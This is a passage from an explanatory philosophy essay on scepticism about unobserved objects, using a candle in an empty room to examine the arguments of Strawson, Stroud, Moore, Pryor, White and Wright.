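4. So anyone who thinks of the world in this way must accept that some things exist while unobserved.

"The same" here means the very same thing, not just one exactly like it. If I leave my hat in a cloakroom and the attendant gives me another just like it, I have not got my hat back. A sceptic might say that we only ever find things exactly like those we left, and can never know that they are the same ones.

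Strawson asks what would happen if we never accepted that anything was the same after a break in observation. Each stretch of observation would then have its own space, with no distance or direction between places in one and places in another. I could not wonder whether the candle I see at eleven is the one I lit at eight, because to wonder this I must already think of both as belonging to one world. The sceptic therefore pretends to accept our way of thinking while quietly rejecting something it depends on.

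This argument is directly about unobserved things, but a careful doubter could question step 3, because some things seem able to stop existing and start again. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and reassembles it a week later, most people would say it is the same watch, but it is far from obvious that there was a watch on the bench all week. A doubter could describe the candle in the same way.

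The doubter can also accept that some things must last without agreeing that the candle does. At every moment somebody is awake and looking at something, so one person's view can cover the gaps in another's. A person can also walk from the candle to the garden and back with their eyes open, seeing or feeling something familiar at every step. These overlapping observations could connect places into a single space, even if things stopped existing when nobody perceived them. Strawson's argument is a bigger problem for someone who denies that anything exists outside their own view, because nobody else's observations can fill the gap when they sleep.

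It gives even less support to the belief that unwatched things behave as usual. We could never recognise a candle again if it came back with a new size, shape and position every time we blinked, but we need it to be recognisable only when we return. A candle that turned blue in the empty room and white again before we came back would cause us no difficulty.

### What we must believe and what is true

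Strawson's argument is a transcendental argument, which starts from something even a sceptic does, such as thinking about lasting objects, and works out what must be true for anyone to do it. In 1968 Barry Stroud objected that such arguments may show that we have to *believe* things continue unobserved, or that it has to look to us as if they do, but our thinking would work just as well if the belief were false. Similarly, an auditor without time to check every invoice has to assume that most are genuine in order to finish the accounts, but a supplier could still have forged them.

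Stroud thought that Strawson needed an extra premise to get from the belief to the fact. We recognise the candle by tests, such as whether it has the same shape and stands in the same place. If passing our best tests guaranteed that it was the same candle, we could sometimes know that it had existed between sightings. But a sceptic will say that a new object could pass them all. To rule this out, Strawson would need something like the verification principle, on which it makes no sense to say that things continue unless we can sometimes find out that they do. Anyone who accepted that principle could use it against the sceptic without the rest of Strawson's argument.

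Strawson largely conceded. In *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), he sided with Hume and Wittgenstein and held that arguments against this kind of scepticism are as idle as the doubts themselves, because neither affects what we believe. That is a reason to stop arguing with people who claim to doubt, but it isn't evidence about the empty room.

### Two hands

Moore insisted that we know things exist when no one perceives them. He had been more cautious in 1903, when he attacked the claim that to be is to be perceived. In that paper he tried to show only that idealists had no good reason for their conclusion, and he wrote that reality might be spiritual for all he knew. He reprinted the paper in *Philosophical Studies* (Moore, 1922), although by then he found it "very confused".

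By 1939 G. E. Moore was offering a proof that external objects exist. Immanuel Kant had called it a scandal that philosophers had to accept the existence of things outside us merely on faith. Moore held up his hands in front of an audience, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that at least two external objects existed. He thought this was a proof because the conclusion followed from the premise, the premise was different from the conclusion, and he knew that the premise was true. He compared it to proving that a page contains three misprints by pointing to each of them.

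Most of the lecture is about what "external" means. If you stare at a white paper star on a black background and then look at a white surface, you see a grey after-image of the star. Nobody else could see that very image, and it could not exist while you were having no experience. But other people could see the paper star, and there is no contradiction in it existing when nobody sees it. Moore calls such things external. Soap bubbles are external too, because even though somebody is often watching a bubble for as long as it lasts, it could have existed unwatched.

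With this definition, the two hands show only that some things *could* exist unperceived, not that any ever do. A defender of a matched rival can accept the whole proof, since the candle may be a real physical object, as a soap bubble is, even if it lasts only while somebody looks at it.

Moore gave a separate proof for the past. He had held up two hands above the desk not long before, so at least two external objects had existed in the past. But everyone in the room had been watching them. To prove that things exist unperceived, he would have to say something like "A candle was burning in the empty room at half past nine, so at least one thing has existed unperceived." The conclusion follows from the premise and differs from it, but the two sides disagree about whether anybody knows the premise.

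### The wheels of a train

Moore believed that people can know things they cannot prove. He could not prove that he was not dreaming during his lecture, because he could not list all his evidence, but he thought the evidence was conclusive. He also claimed to know about unseen things. *More on Moore's Realism*, a set of course notes, quotes his example of passengers in a moving train, who cannot see the wheels under their carriage. According to phenomenalism, the train consists only of the experiences they have and those they would have in other circumstances, so it is a mistake to think that the carriage is really running on wheels. Moore answers that when we travel by train, we plainly believe there are wheels.

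This example is much more like the candle example than the hands example is, and it concerns behaviour as well as existence, because the passengers believe that the wheels are turning. But it shows only what they believe. A defender of a matched rival could agree that phenomenalism misdescribes the passengers' belief, but still hold that it is false whenever nobody at all can perceive the wheels.

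Moore's answer to such a person is a comparison of certainties. In an essay on Russell's scepticism, he counted four assumptions behind it and said that he was more certain of knowing that he was holding a pencil than he was of any of them. Probability shows why he had to choose. If a sceptic's assumptions together entail that I do not know there are wheels under the train, then

$$P(\text{all the assumptions are true}) \le 1 - P(\text{I know there are wheels})$$

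Suppose four assumptions each seem 90% likely to me and are independent. The probability that all four are true is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If I am also 99% sure that I know about the wheels, my opinions are inconsistent, since the probability that all four assumptions are true can then be at most 1%. Logic does not determine which opinion I should change. Moore kept his belief in the everyday fact, which is reasonable when the sceptic's argument depends on something as doubtful as Stace's account of induction.

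Moore's reply is less effective against the calculation with the ruler. There the sceptic assumes only that two hypotheses predict the same measurements, and concludes that measuring will not help us choose between them. Moore could accept this and still say that he knows the candle was burning. But he would then be claiming to know something that no observation favours over its rival, and being sure of it does not explain how he could know it.

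He also left open what such knowledge amounts to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore*, he first thought that phenomenalism cast doubt on whether material objects exist, but later held that it might correctly describe what their existence consists in. By 1925 he was certain of truisms such as that the earth had existed for many years before his birth, but was willing to let philosophers argue about how to analyse them. So someone could be as certain about the wheels as the later Moore was and still think that their existence consists in what a person would see by looking under the carriage.

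### Believing what we see

Moore did not explain how he knew he had hands. The American philosopher James Pryor proposed an explanation in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000). He argued that when I seem to see a hand, that experience by itself gives me some justification for believing there is a hand. I do not first need a reason to think that I am awake or that my eyes are working. If I learn that someone has been putting wax hands around the room, I lose this justification, but until then I may rely on what I see. Pryor calls this view dogmatism, without meaning it as a criticism.

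Pryor's view fits beliefs about hands I can see better than beliefs about a candle no one is watching. At eleven I seem to see 14 cm of candle, and on this view I may believe that it is there. Perhaps memory works similarly, so I may also believe that there were 20 cm at eight. A defender of a matched rival accepts both beliefs. But neither experience shows me a candle at half past nine, or how fast it was burning then. I have to infer these things, and Pryor's rule is about beliefs that need no inference.

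One could widen the rule to cover anything that strongly seems true, whether or not it seems so to the senses. It does seem obvious that the candle went on burning, so the wider rule would cover both existence and behaviour. But it would also let the king in Wittgenstein's example believe that the world began with him, if his teachers had made that seem obvious enough.

There is also a mathematical objection, which the philosopher Roger White pressed against dogmatism in 2006. Let $R$ be a matched rival about the candle and $E$ the discovery of 14 cm at eleven, and suppose for simplicity that $R$ makes $E$ certain. Then

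$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(R)}{P(E)} \ge P(R)$$

Finding the candle at 14 cm can therefore never make the matched rival less probable. For the person who started with 50% for continuity, 49% for the simple rivals and 1% for the matched one, the evidence raised continuity to 98%, but it also raised the matched rival to about 2%. So whatever entitles them to dismiss that rival must have been in place before they opened the door. Pryor responded by doubting that ordinary probabilities can represent a person who has no reasons yet on either side.

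### Wright and the polling station

The British philosopher Crispin Wright thinks that Moore's proof fails for a related reason. Suppose you see a woman mark a piece of paper, fold it and put it in a box. You conclude that she has voted, and therefore that an election is taking place. The last step is valid, since nobody can vote without an election. But what you saw is evidence of voting only if you already had reason to think that there was an election. If officials often rehearse the procedure with volunteers, you cannot learn from watching her that this is a real election.

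Wright thinks Moore made the same mistake. The experience of seeming to see a hand supports "Here is a hand" only for somebody already entitled to think there is a material world, so Moore could not use the hand to show that there is one. Pryor disagrees, because he thinks the experience supports the belief on its own. Wright's objection is more convincing when we apply it to the candle. A 14 cm candle at eleven is evidence that a flame was burning at half past nine only if we may already assume that things carry on in empty rooms. If we then conclude from the flame that some things exist unobserved, we are concluding something we had already assumed.

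Wright argued in 2004 that we can be entitled to trust some assumptions without evidence. Roughly, we are entitled to an assumption if our investigation depends on it, we have no good reason to think it false, and any attempt to support it would rely on something no more secure.

As with Wittgenstein's hinges, a chemist who leaves a solution to crystallise overnight in a locked laboratory can do without such an assumption, and needs to assume only that in the morning the crystals will be as they would be after a night of growing. A fire investigator who asks when the flames reached the roof of an empty warehouse has to assume more, because the question has no answer if the warehouse did not exist that night. For inquiries about the unobserved past itself, Wright's entitlement would cover both the existence and the behaviour of unseen things, since the investigator has to assume that unwatched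 timber burns like watched timber.

An entitlement of this kind resembles the presumption of innocence. A court has to start from some assumption, and under this one jurors must acquit if the prosecution proves nothing, but the presumption is not evidence that the defendant is innocent. Likewise, the investigator may be right to proceed as if the warehouse was there, even though the entitlement doesn't make it any more probable that it was. Someone trying to work out when things vanish and return would depend on a different assumption. They too could say that they have no good reason to think it false and know of nothing more secure to support it with. If the investigator is entitled to one assumption and this person is not entitled to the other, there must be some further difference between the assumptions, such as one requiring fewer exceptions in the laws of nature.
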